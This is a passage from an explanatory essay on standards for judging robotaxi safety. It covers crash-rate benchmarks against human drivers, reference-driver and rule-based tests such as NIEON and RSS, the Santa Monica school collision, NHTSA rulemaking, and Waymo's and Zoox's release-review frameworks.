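| City | Waymo's benchmark | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 |

For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is more than five times the IIHS one. The correction for under-reporting explains a factor of only about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban region, including Oakland. A new company with 3 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco would pass on Waymo's benchmark, with 55 percent fewer than human drivers, but fail on the IIHS one, with well over twice as many.

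Waymo meets this standard with either baseline. Its injury rates are 47 to 63 percent below even the lower IIHS baselines in all four cities, although its rates include more minor cases.

### Tesla and Zoox

Most other companies do not release enough data for such a comparison. US rules require companies to report crashes but not mileage, and according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that discloses its mileage voluntarily. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had 53 incidents in the IIHS sample, ten of which the researchers considered possibly reportable. Nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from these counts without knowing its mileage.

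Journalists have used estimates to compare Tesla's robotaxis with human drivers. Fortune (2026) estimated that the robotaxis in Austin had driven about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, with 14 crashes. At the rate Tesla gives for average drivers, one minor collision per 229,000 miles, people would have had three or four collisions over that distance. At a federal estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles, they would have had 1.6. Tesla's cars therefore crashed about four or eight times as often as human drivers, depending on the baseline, even though each car carried a safety monitor who could intervene (Jacobs, *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*).

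Both ratios may be unfair to Tesla, because its count includes incidents that a human driver might never report. If only 22 percent of its 14 crashes were reportable, as in the IIHS sample, Tesla would have had about three reportable crashes, or 3.8 per million miles. That is slightly below the IIHS human rate for all four cities together (4.06) and slightly above its rate for Austin (3.48). The true proportion is probably higher, since the federal reporting threshold rose in June 2025, before these crashes. Tesla redacts its reports so heavily that outside researchers would struggle to tell which crashes were reportable.

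*Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports a claim the company made in July 2026. "Notable" is Tesla's word and not a category in crash statistics. Human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reportable crashes over that distance. Even if "notable" covers all such crashes, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a one in five chance of having none.

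### Objections to the comparison

Robotaxis often drive empty, which lowers their injury count because there are no passengers to injure. Of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved a car with nobody inside. Six of those 31 caused a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes involving occupied cars. If crashes involving empty cars had caused injuries at the same rate as those involving occupied cars, the number of injury crashes would rise from 21 to about 29, or 0.58 per million miles, still far below the human figure of 1.49. Waymo adds that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and its advantage on airbag deployments is just as large.

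Differences in the roads driven are harder to account for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the study happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or lower, compared with 8 percent of the human drivers' crashes, but a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. Nobody has the human mileage data to adjust for either difference. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and its data include no appreciable snow. The results therefore apply to the conditions Waymo has already driven in, and a new city with icy streets would need new evidence.

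Waymo's staff designed its benchmark, but they published the method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the underlying crash list and mileage. The IIHS study is a useful check but not a fully independent one, because it relies on Waymo's mileage and on crash descriptions written by the companies, and two of its three authors had worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for such studies. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey calls the cars safer "on a limited scale" and warns that the federal data are not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

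The human baseline also changes. In the San Francisco region, the human crash rate fell by a quarter between 2023 and 2024, from 2.72 to 2.03 per million miles. The number of crashes fell by only 4 percent, but the official mileage estimate rose by 29 percent, and Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting. A policy with 2.4 crashes per million miles in both years would have met the standard in 2023 but not in 2024.

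Improvements in human-driven cars also raise the standard. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking roughly halves rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. Adding it to a fleet that lacked it would cut crashes by about 12 percent, and a policy that had been 10 percent safer than that fleet would then be slightly more dangerous than the fleet. Waymo's margin is too large for this to matter much. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

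Critics can also question whether the human average should include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, and impaired or distracted driving accounts for 10 percent of the miles and 40 percent of the crashes. The other drivers then have 2.4 crashes in 0.9 million miles, or about 2.7 per million. A policy with 3.6 crashes per million miles would crash 10 percent less often than the average driver but 35 percent more often than a sober, attentive one.

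Supporters of positive risk balance can answer that robotaxis replace bad drivers as well as good ones, so the average is the right comparison for a city's total injuries. This argument is less convincing for a passenger who would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober professional driver. Waymo has found no public data for a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers.

Teoh and colleagues think it reasonable to compare robotaxis with the way people actually drive, but say that a lower crash rate does not by itself make a system safe. Waymo also does not treat its crash record as proof that its system is safe enough, and uses other criteria to decide on each release beforehand. One of its tests compares the policy's ability to avoid collisions with that of a modelled driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict". Waymo cannot easily express that standard as a crash rate, because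 nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state.

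## The view that each situation must be handled as a competent driver or a written rule requires

Suppose a city's robotaxis encounter 10,000 cars cutting in and 100 children running into the road in one year. Compared with human drivers in the same situations, they have 50 fewer collisions with the cars and five more with the children. They have 45 fewer collisions overall, so they satisfy a positive risk balance unless a collision with a child is given more than ten times the weight of a collision with a car. Some people would still want the policy corrected, because human drivers would have avoided hitting those five children.

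Proponents of this view judge a car by what it should have done in each situation. They decide what that is either by putting a reference driver, a modelled human with specified reactions, into the same situation and seeing what happens, or by writing a rule. Engineers can apply either standard in simulation before a release, whereas comparing crash rates requires millions of miles of driving first.

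### The competent and careful driver

UN Regulation 157 governs automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed within a motorway lane. These systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation's guidance uses a model of a "competent and careful" driver to determine which collisions were preventable. When another car cuts in, this driver notices once the other car is 0.375 metres off the centre of its lane, spends 0.4 seconds judging the risk, and starts to brake 0.75 seconds later. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to about 7.6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road.

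Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the car cutting in holds a steady 30 km/h. The gap between them shrinks by 9.6 metres before the modelled driver brakes, and by another 7 metres before their speeds match. If the gap was 20 metres when the movement became noticeable, the modelled driver avoids the collision, and the system has to avoid it too. If it was 12 metres, the modelled driver crashes and the collision counts as unpreventable. A computer that began braking after 0.3 seconds would need only about 9.5 metres, so a collision can count as unpreventable under this standard even if a good machine would avoid it.

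A "careful and competent driver" can also be defined without reaction times. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the British government's consultation on its safety principles, reports that the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a test for lane keeping systems in which the term means someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

On 24 June 2026, UN members adopted a broader regulation for vehicles that need no human driver, with the United States, China, Japan and Europe voting in favour, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The draft required, as a general concept, that such vehicles be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver".

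Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to draw up principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer than they would be without them.

In a draft statement published on 17 June 2026, the government proposes a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers. It explains that this is already stricter than the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted, or capable but careless. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought this standard too low for machines with such capabilities. The government replies in *Automated vehicles* that nobody has defined a higher one, and that demanding more than the UN does would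 delay the vehicles and their benefits.

The draft also rejects a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a developer has met such a target, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles have been authorised and put on the road. This is a good argument for judging behaviour instead, which an official can examine before authorising the vehicles.

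However, the draft's ten principles describe that behaviour in very general terms. The third calls for "safe, timely and contextually appropriate action" in response to hazards, and the seventh for consideration around children and other vulnerable people, but an engineer could not calculate a speed from either. The tenth is more specific, and under it any comparison with human drivers should use people who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, and who drive in comparable places. This would exclude drunk drivers from the human benchmark, although whether they belong in it is disputed.

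In six public workshops for the government, participants gave the phrase "careful and competent" moderate support but found it somewhat ambiguous. When asked what it meant, they tended to describe behaviour, and one suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark. Britain's driving test agency has adapted its examiners' framework to automated vehicles, initially for commercial pilot schemes.

Examiners can pass a learner after a short drive because people generalise in familiar ways. Someone who waits properly at one pedestrian crossing will almost certainly wait at the next, even if it has different paint and the sun is lower. An examiner can be less sure of this with a learned policy, and would have to see it in many more situations before drawing the same conclusion. The British government expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be collectively as safe as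 those drivers. That may well be true, but a short list of observed behaviours cannot rule out rare failures.

According to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026), the consultation was to run until 9 September 2026, and the final statement would go before Parliament in 2027.

### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo has defined a reference driver precisely enough to simulate. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, call it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict". They point out that no real driver performs at this level all the time, because everybody glances away from the road now and then. In simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes, replacing the person who had to react with a NIEON driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent.

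The model first decides when the driver reacts. Its response time follows a straight line,

response time = a + b × ramp-up time,

where the ramp-up time is how long the surprising event takes to unfold. A pedestrian who darts out has a short ramp-up time, and a car that drifts slowly out of its lane has a long one. Waymo estimated the line from recordings of people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. With invented values of a = 0.4 seconds and b = 0.6, the driver would react to a half-second event in 0.7 seconds and to a two-second event in 1.6.

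Lowering *a* makes the driver quicker in every situation, much like choosing a better percentile of the human population. Waymo uses a lower value for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, so its policy has to beat a quicker driver where people are more exposed. Waymo says it lowers both values over time.

Next, the model selects the driver's response by simulating braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeping whichever turns out best. Real drivers have to pick one without knowing the outcome, so this makes NIEON harder to beat.

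Waymo runs its policy and NIEON through the same library of conflicts, all of which somebody else starts, for example by running a red light. Engineers build the library by combining types of road user, manoeuvre, road layout and traffic control, discarding combinations that cannot lead to a conflict, and adding complications such as a blocked view or low sun. They check the library against crash databases, recordings of human driving and Waymo's own logs.

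A scenario is useful only if good and bad drivers get different results in it. The engineers therefore run NIEON at several response times and test whether its failure rates differ. Suppose that in one group of scenarios the standard driver crashes 20 percent of the time and a slower one 25 percent. The usual statistic for such a comparison is

z = (0.25 − 0.20) / √(0.20 × 0.80 / n),

where n is the number of scenarios. With 100 scenarios, z is 1.25, which could easily be chance. With 400, it is 2.5, which probably isn't. If a group cannot tell the drivers apart, Waymo adds scenarios to it.

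Most of the scenarios start on a test track, where staff act out the conflict and the car's sensors record it. Dummies stand in for pedestrians when the manoeuvre would be too dangerous. Engineers can alter speeds and positions in the recording to make the conflict more urgent. They fully simulate the sensor data for scenarios that are too fast to stage or that involve something the track lacks, such as a tram. To check the simulator, Waymo repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with soft dummies and requires the simulator to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests.

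The result depends on two counts. The first is the number of collisions, excluding those where another vehicle hits only the rear of the car or hits the car while it is stationary. The second is the number of serious injury events, meaning collisions in which the estimated probability of serious injury passes a threshold. The threshold is 5 percent for collisions between vehicles, 1.5 percent for child pedestrians, and 10 percent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.

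Waymo sorts the scenarios into "safety groups" by type of conflict and type of road user. For each group, write C for the number of collisions and S for the number of serious injury events. The policy passes if

C(policy) ≤ C(NIEON) and S(policy) ≤ S(NIEON)

in every safety group, and also across all the vehicle scenarios and all the pedestrian and cyclist scenarios. Good results with cars cutting in therefore cannot make up for bad ones with pedestrians, and the policy in the opening example, with its five extra children, would fail.

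Before it began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo tested its policy on more than 13,000 scenarios in 35 safety groups. The policy passed, though Kusano and colleagues do not report by how much. The average group would have held about 370 scenarios, so a policy could do worse than NIEON in several of them and still pass. The test is therefore less strict than "in each situation" suggests. Waymo accepts this because no policy could realistically beat a driver who always picks the best manoeuvre in every scenario.

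It also covers only the situations in the library. Waymo reviewed 419 collisions that its simulator predicted would have happened if test drivers had not taken over from the software. The library had no scenario similar to 106 of them (25 percent), and 46 of those involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unfamiliar ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps. Finding so many gaps at that stage is a reason to keep looking, but it also shows that road testing can reveal situations the engineers had not thought of.

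Even a precise test leaves some decisions to people. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version of the policy had more simulated collisions than the previous version, which had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. The new version braked early and hard. Waymo judged this behaviour more cautious, noted that it still met the criteria, and made no further changes. That was probably sensible, but the engineers had to examine the behaviour as well as the score to reach that decision.

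Waymo has since worked with Delft University of Technology on another driver model. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) aims to explain evasive driving with one principle, whereas NIEON uses separate models for when and how a driver reacts. Active inference is a neuroscience theory that people act to bring what they perceive closer to what they expect and prefer. Such a model could choose between braking and swerving under uncertainty, as a person must. Waymo employed four of the researchers and funded part of the work at Delft, so an independent check would be valuable before a regulator relied on the model.

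### A child in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had climbed out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed quickly in front of it, behind a large SUV. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, states that her injuries were minor.

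Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her, and that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so an impact at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph. If the figures are right, the policy reacted far better than an attentive person would have. The statement does not include the calculation behind the model's result.

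The comparison leaves out how fast the car was already travelling. "This same situation" presumably means that the modelled driver was also doing 17 mph when the child appeared, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly.

A slightly lower speed would have let the Waymo car stop short of the girl. Under constant braking, the distance a car covers while slowing from speed v to speed w is proportional to v² − w². A car that slows from 17 to 6 mph in a certain distance could therefore stop in that distance from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. By this estimate, 15 mph would have been slow enough, given the same reactions.

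The human driver would have benefited from a lower speed too. Suppose that both brake at 7.5 metres per second squared and that the human takes 0.8 seconds to start. Waymo's figures then imply that its policy took about half a second, and the speeds at impact would be roughly these:

| Speed when the child appears | Waymo's policy | Attentive human |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops in time | 9 mph |
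| 13 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |

A human who had chosen 13 mph would have done better than the policy did at 17. The response time and braking are assumptions, and the table leaves out the girl's movement. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. A slightly slower car might have missed her.

It is harder to say whether a careful driver would have chosen 13 or 15 mph. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, and many people would have driven faster than Waymo's car did. But the car had left a 15 mph school zone about 40 feet earlier, and it was drop-off time. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Five days after the collision, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had "exercised appropriate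 caution" in those circumstances. In March the NTSB said all aspects of the crash remained under investigation.

NIEON cannot be used to answer that question, because it describes how a driver responds once something surprising has begun. The modelled driver in Regulation 157 has the same limitation. Both measure reactions, which computers are especially good at, and neither accounts for whether a car slowed down early.

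Engineers could extend a reference driver to choose its own speed, but they would need to know how fast careful people drive past schools. Recordings of ordinary traffic include careless people, so the engineers would have to decide whom to leave out. They could instead ask driving examiners what speed is right. In either case, somebody would have to decide what careful driving is before the reference driver could reproduce it.

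### A following distance that anyone can check

Written rules can specify the speed and distance a car should keep before anything surprising happens. The best-known set is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns common-sense principles, such as not hitting the car in front and taking care where visibility is poor, into formulas. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published it in 2017.

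The formula for following distance comes from a worst case. A car is travelling at speed v_r behind another at speed v_f, and the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at a rate of b_max. It stops after travelling v_f² / (2b_max).

The rear car needs a response time, ρ, before it brakes. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at a rate of a, which takes it a distance of v_r ρ + ½aρ² and raises its speed to v_r + aρ. It then brakes at a rate of at least b_min and needs a further (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) to stop. If it brakes no harder than the front car, the two do not touch as long as the initial gap is at least

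d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_f² / (2b_max).

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose one car is following another, both at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 2 metres per second squared during a response time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 4. It covers 7.2 metres before it brakes and 27.7 metres while braking, and the front car covers 12.1 metres. The required gap is therefore 7.2 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 22.8 metres.

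A rule like this is useful because engineers can identify a violation and trace its cause. If the logs show a gap of 15 metres at those speeds, the car broke the rule, whether or not anybody was hurt. Engineers can then find out whether the perception system measured the distance wrongly or the policy selected too short a gap, which they could not learn from an average crash rate. An onboard program can also apply the formula to each trajectory the policy proposes and reject those that come too close, without using any information about how the policy produced them.

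The rule also helps to assign responsibility, which is where the name comes from. Under the model's assumptions, cars never collide with one another if they all keep their distance and respond as the model requires. After a collision, investigators can therefore look for the car that broke a rule. This may reassure a manufacturer that fears blame for other people's driving.

But the guarantee depends on the values engineers put into the formula. If they assume that the rear car will brake at 6 metres per second squared instead of 4, the required gap falls from 22.8 to 13.6 metres. If they keep 4 but allow a full second to respond, the gap rises to 34.4 metres. The derivation doesn't determine which values to use. Cautious values leave long gaps that other drivers fill, and the car has to drop back each time.

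The front car could also stop faster than RSS's worst case assumes. If it hits a stationary lorry, it stops in almost no distance, and the rear car would need a gap of about 35 metres. RSS excludes this case by assuming that no car stops faster than b_max, because cars that left room for it would take up far more road.

Hidden pedestrians pose the same problem in a more serious form. Suppose a car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7.5 metres per second squared. If a child could step out 7 metres ahead, the car can be sure of stopping in time only if it is going no faster than 16 mph. The limit falls to 11 mph at 4 metres and about 6.5 mph at 2 metres. A car on a city street constantly passes gaps between parked vehicles, and if it allowed for a child running out of every one, it would move at little more than walking pace.

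Somebody has to decide which hidden dangers are reasonable to expect. A rule could require the car to expect children running near schools at drop-off time and adults on foot elsewhere. That rule would have slowed the car in Santa Monica. Because the assumption would be explicit, others could object to it. But people would still have to settle how much caution is appropriate, just as they would with a reference driver.

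### Ranking rules that conflict

Rules can also contradict one another. Suppose a delivery lorry blocks the lane on a street where a solid line forbids crossing to the other side. The car can obey the line and perhaps wait for an hour, or it can break the law by passing the lorry, though this may put nobody in danger.

In 2019, Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a developer that later became part of Motional, proposed a general way to handle such conflicts. In their scheme, a path scores zero on a rule if it complies, and higher the more seriously it violates the rule. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more seriously, it scores lower on some rule of higher priority.

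For the blocked lane, a simple rulebook might rank avoiding collisions first, staying on the correct side of the line second and making progress third. If neither waiting nor crossing the line would cause a collision, the car waits for as long as the lorry stays, because waiting does better on the second rule. A developer who finds that absurd can rank progress above staying on the correct side, but the car will then cross lines to save a few seconds. A better fix is to count crossing as a violation only when there is oncoming traffic or the lorry has just stopped, though each such exception makes the rulebook longer.

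Censi and colleagues allow two rules to have equal priority, or no priority relative to each other. A developer can therefore write down only the priorities that people agree on, such as protecting people before property, and leave the rest open. The rulebook may then not determine which of two paths is better, in which case the policy or an engineer has to choose.

A ranking does solve one problem that a reward function creates. In the earlier school bus example, the car could earn more reward by passing illegally if the wait was long enough. Under a rulebook that ranks stopping for the bus above making progress, no delay justifies passing, so nobody has to choose a penalty large enough to cover every possible wait.

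Engineers face the choice again when the car is unsure of the facts. Suppose low sun hides the bus's lights and the car estimates a 0.1 percent chance that they are flashing. If the rulebook counts expected violations, passing scores slightly worse than waiting on the higher rule, and under a strict ranking no lower rule can make up the difference. The car will therefore wait behind every parked school bus it cannot see perfectly, just as it would if the penalty for passing illegally were infinite. Engineers can tell the car to ignore very small probabilities, but to set the threshold they must again weigh needless waits against illegal passes.

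Like RSS, a rulebook makes decisions easy to trace. After an incident, engineers can see which rules took priority over others, and a regulator or the public can dispute that ranking without understanding the neural network. People disagree about when an ordinary driver would be right to bend the law, and a rulebook at least shows what the developer decided.

No list of rules covers everything a car will meet. If firefighters have laid a hose across an otherwise empty lane, a car with no rule on hoses may treat it as a harmless strip on the road surface and drive over it without recording a violation. General rules at the top of the rulebook can fill some of these gaps. A rule against hitting people would hold the car back if a child was still in the road after a school bus's signals stopped, a case the Texas statute misses. A rule against obstructing emergency work might stop it from driving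 over the hose, if it could recognise emergency work. But the more general a rule is, the more applying it depends on the kind of judgement that the developer wanted the rules to replace.

### The planned US standard

On 10 March 2026, NHTSA announced that it would begin writing performance requirements for automated driving, which it expects to lead to one or more Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA explains that, by law, such a standard must meet a need for safety, be practicable and use objective terms. Its test procedures must also let manufacturers make sure that their vehicles comply. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so a requirement to drive like a careful person would be of little use to them unless it specified what to measure.

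NHTSA would start the planned rule, RIN 2127-AM99, by asking the public how to assess these vehicles. It then expects to identify "behavioral competencies", things an automated vehicle must be able to do, and to write objective and repeatable tests for them. It also plans to find metrics that predict and track safety outcomes.

In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, said in an interview that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". According to Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026), officials want to finish the rulemaking before President Trump's current term ends. The article links the rulemaking to robotaxis that drove through construction zones at speed, got in the way of emergency crews, and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses.

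To provide certainty about school buses, NHTSA could specify a test in which a car approaches from behind at a set speed while the bus's red lights are flashing, and must stop and stay stopped. NHTSA would have to choose the stopping distance because state laws differ on it. For a car approaching from the front, the correct response would vary by state. A test of whether a car takes enough care near a school at drop-off time would need to set a speed, and the dispute over Santa Monica is about what that speed should be.

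NHTSA has only begun this work, and manufacturers still have no federal driving test to pass. The US transport department published a national strategy for automated vehicles on 3 September 2026, but Mondaq's *The Road Ahead For Driverless Vehicles* (2026) describes it as guidance with no binding obligations. In October the agency turned to tyres and to the lamps on automated vehicles, according to Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), and it scheduled a workshop on automated driving for 1 and 2 December.

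## The view that enough is a documented judgement about remaining risk

A car could pass every driving test NHTSA might write and still have a fault that none of the tests covers, so somebody would have to decide whether the remaining risk was small enough to accept. Waymo and many safety engineers think no single figure is enough to decide this. In their view, responsible people at the company should examine all the evidence about one version of the software, for one operating domain and one fleet size, and record why they consider the remaining risk reasonable. If any of these changed, they would have to decide again.

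Favarò and colleagues argue that a car should be judged on both its average performance and its conduct in particular situations. Averages can hide individual failures, and a car that does well in a library of scenarios may still crash too often in ordinary traffic. Waymo therefore examines both before each release.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

These engineers apply the standard of "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how ISO 26262, the international standard on faults in vehicle electronics, defines safety. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. It is unreasonable if people would judge it unacceptable in the context, according to "valid societal moral concepts". The definition sets no numerical limit. US vehicle safety law also uses the term unreasonable risk, but Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, points out that NHTSA mostly determines what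 is unreasonable when it investigates defects and violations.

ISO 26262 deals with things that break, such as a brake controller that stops responding. But a learned policy can drive past a stopped school bus while every component works as designed. ISO 21448 covers hazards like this, which come from inadequate or poorly specified functions, as well as foreseeable misuse. It distinguishes an acceptance criterion, the level of risk a developer will accept, from a validation target, the evidence needed to show that the system meets it. For example, a developer might accept one injury crash per million miles. Three million test miles without such a crash would support the claim that the system meets this criterion with about 95 percent confidence, because a system that only just failed it would have about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of driving that far without an injury crash.

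UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that the car stops for school buses with flashing lights. The argument would be that the car detects the lights throughout its operating domain and that the policy stops the car whenever it detects them, with test results supporting each part. If a reviewer found that no test covered low sun, the claim would fail until someone supplied the evidence or excluded low sun from the domain. UL 4600 lists many topics that a safety case should address, but it sets no pass mark for driving.

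### Waymo's twelve criteria

Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, divided the hazards of a robotaxi service into those of the vehicle and its hardware, those of its driving behaviour, and those of running the service. The twelve criteria that Waymo published in 2025 cover all three:

| Criterion | What Waymo examines | Basis for passing |
|---|---|---|
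| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets and completed analyses, plus a judgement of their thoroughness |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and what harm it could do | Judged risk |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | Pass or fail, then judged risk for any failures |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that others start | Minimum scores against a reference driver |
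| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Human benchmark, plus a judgement of confidence and trend |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Minimum scores and target rates, plus a review of selected events |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Qualitative judgement across all the evidence |
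| High severity assessment | Foreseeable situations that could injure someone badly | Coverage and performance, plus a judgement about situations not yet found |
| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, assuming the worst plausible outcome | A resolution for every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Judged risk, with review and deadlines for anything above "very low" |
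| Field safety | Hazards that appear in service | Judgement of the monitoring and the response |

The clearest numerical thresholds are for collision avoidance, predicted collisions, impeded progress and traffic law. Impeded progress would cover the cars that stood at intersections during the San Francisco power cut. Several other criteria measure whether Waymo has finished work such as analysing a hazard or resolving a bug, but finishing that work does not guarantee that the engineers judged the hazard correctly.

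Waymo does not publish its current thresholds with the criteria, and one appears in the paper only as "X%". Kusano and colleagues published the pass rule for collision avoidance as of 2022, and Waymo has explained how it calculates human crash rates. For most other criteria, an outsider can learn what Waymo measures but not what result it would accept. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on which measures to use, and then on minimum values. That order is sensible for writing a common standard, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether Waymo's own thresholds are strict.

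The company also has no formula for combining the twelve results. One argument against requiring a pass on every criterion is that safe versions would often fail by chance. Suppose each criterion has a 5 percent chance of giving a bad result for a safe version. If the results were independent and one failure meant rejection, Waymo would reject 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent, of its safe versions. But a company that can weigh a bad result against good ones can also talk itself into a release. Waymo's main protection against this is setting the targets before each evaluation.

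Three levels of staff take part in the decision. Each method has an owner, who proposes targets and later reports on how the new version performed. A steering committee of senior leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets at the start and the release at the end. A separate team writes the safety case, which is the argument that this process, consistently applied, will keep the risk reasonable from one version to the next. The team also looks for reasons the argument might be wrong, and another internal reviewer checks its work for bias.

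### A new version goes through the review

Suppose a company with these criteria has a policy that often waits behind parked school buses whose lights are off. Engineers retrain it to wait less. Before they test the new version, the Safety Board approves a target for buses with flashing lights, which is no more than one illegal pass in 1,000 encounters. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

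The new version does well on impeded progress because it waits needlessly for 1 percent of parked buses, down from 8 percent. Its predicted collision rate barely changes, since most illegal passes don't cause a collision. It also passes the collision avoidance tests, in which another road user always starts the conflict. But in 5,000 simulated encounters with buses flashing their lights, it makes 20 illegal passes. The target allows five, and the current version made two.

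The owner of the traffic law criterion reports this result, and the owner of the criterion on vulnerable road users adds that children were waiting to cross in several of the 20 cases. The steering committee recommends against release, and the Safety Board agrees. The Board could have approved the version only for hours when no school buses run, but decides the gain is not worth the complication. At Waymo, no criterion formally outranks the others, but according to Favarò and colleagues, single events have blocked whole releases.

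The engineers find that the new training examples included many parked buses in low sun, and that the policy learned from them to treat faint lights as if they were off. They correct the examples and retrain the policy. Because this is another new version, the company has to check again for needless waits and for regressions elsewhere. The retrained policy makes four illegal passes in 5,000 encounters, with needless waits at 2 percent.

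Four is within the target but twice the current version's two, though the difference could easily be chance. The Safety Board can ask for more simulated encounters to narrow the uncertainty, but it still has to decide whether shorter queues behind parked buses justify any increase in illegal passes. An engineer faced the same trade-off when choosing the penalty in the reward function, but now more people make the choice, with more evidence, and they have to write down their reasons.

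If the board approves the version, it also decides how to release it, which Favarò and colleagues treat as part of controlling the risk. The board can leave out new conditions such as denser fog, start with a few cars, limit the fleet's total mileage, and divide that mileage among cities according to how well the company understands each one. If the version might cause as many as 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, a limit of 200,000 miles keeps the expected number of injury crashes at or below 0.3. The limit reduces the total harm from a mistaken approval, but a child at a particular bus stop is in just as much danger each time one of the cars arrives. The company also has to monitor the cars closely, since a fix that passes in simulation may not work on the road.

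### Adding up the risk at Zoox

In August 2026 Zoox published a framework that comes closer to a single number. Zoox's robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals, so the company could not accumulate millions of supervised miles in it, as Waymo had in ordinary cars. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) quotes Qi Hommes, the vice president responsible, as saying that Zoox relied on a "more analytical" approach using simulation and data.

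Zoox (2026) estimates how many miles its cars will travel, on average, per collision, per injury and per death. The estimate combines risks from the driving software, the vehicle and the operation of the fleet, including mistakes by the remote staff who advise a car when it requests help. Before Zoox makes any safety-relevant change to software, hardware or operations, the combined estimate has to meet targets derived from human crash data, which Zoox adjusts for the speeds of the roads its cars use.

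Combining the risks can change the decision. Suppose the target is one injury per 2 million miles. The software alone would cause one per 2.5 million, vehicle faults one per 20 million and operational mistakes one per 10 million. The combined rate per million miles is

1/2.5 + 1/20 + 1/10 = 0.55,

or one injury per 1.8 million miles. The software would meet the target by itself, but the service as a whole does not.

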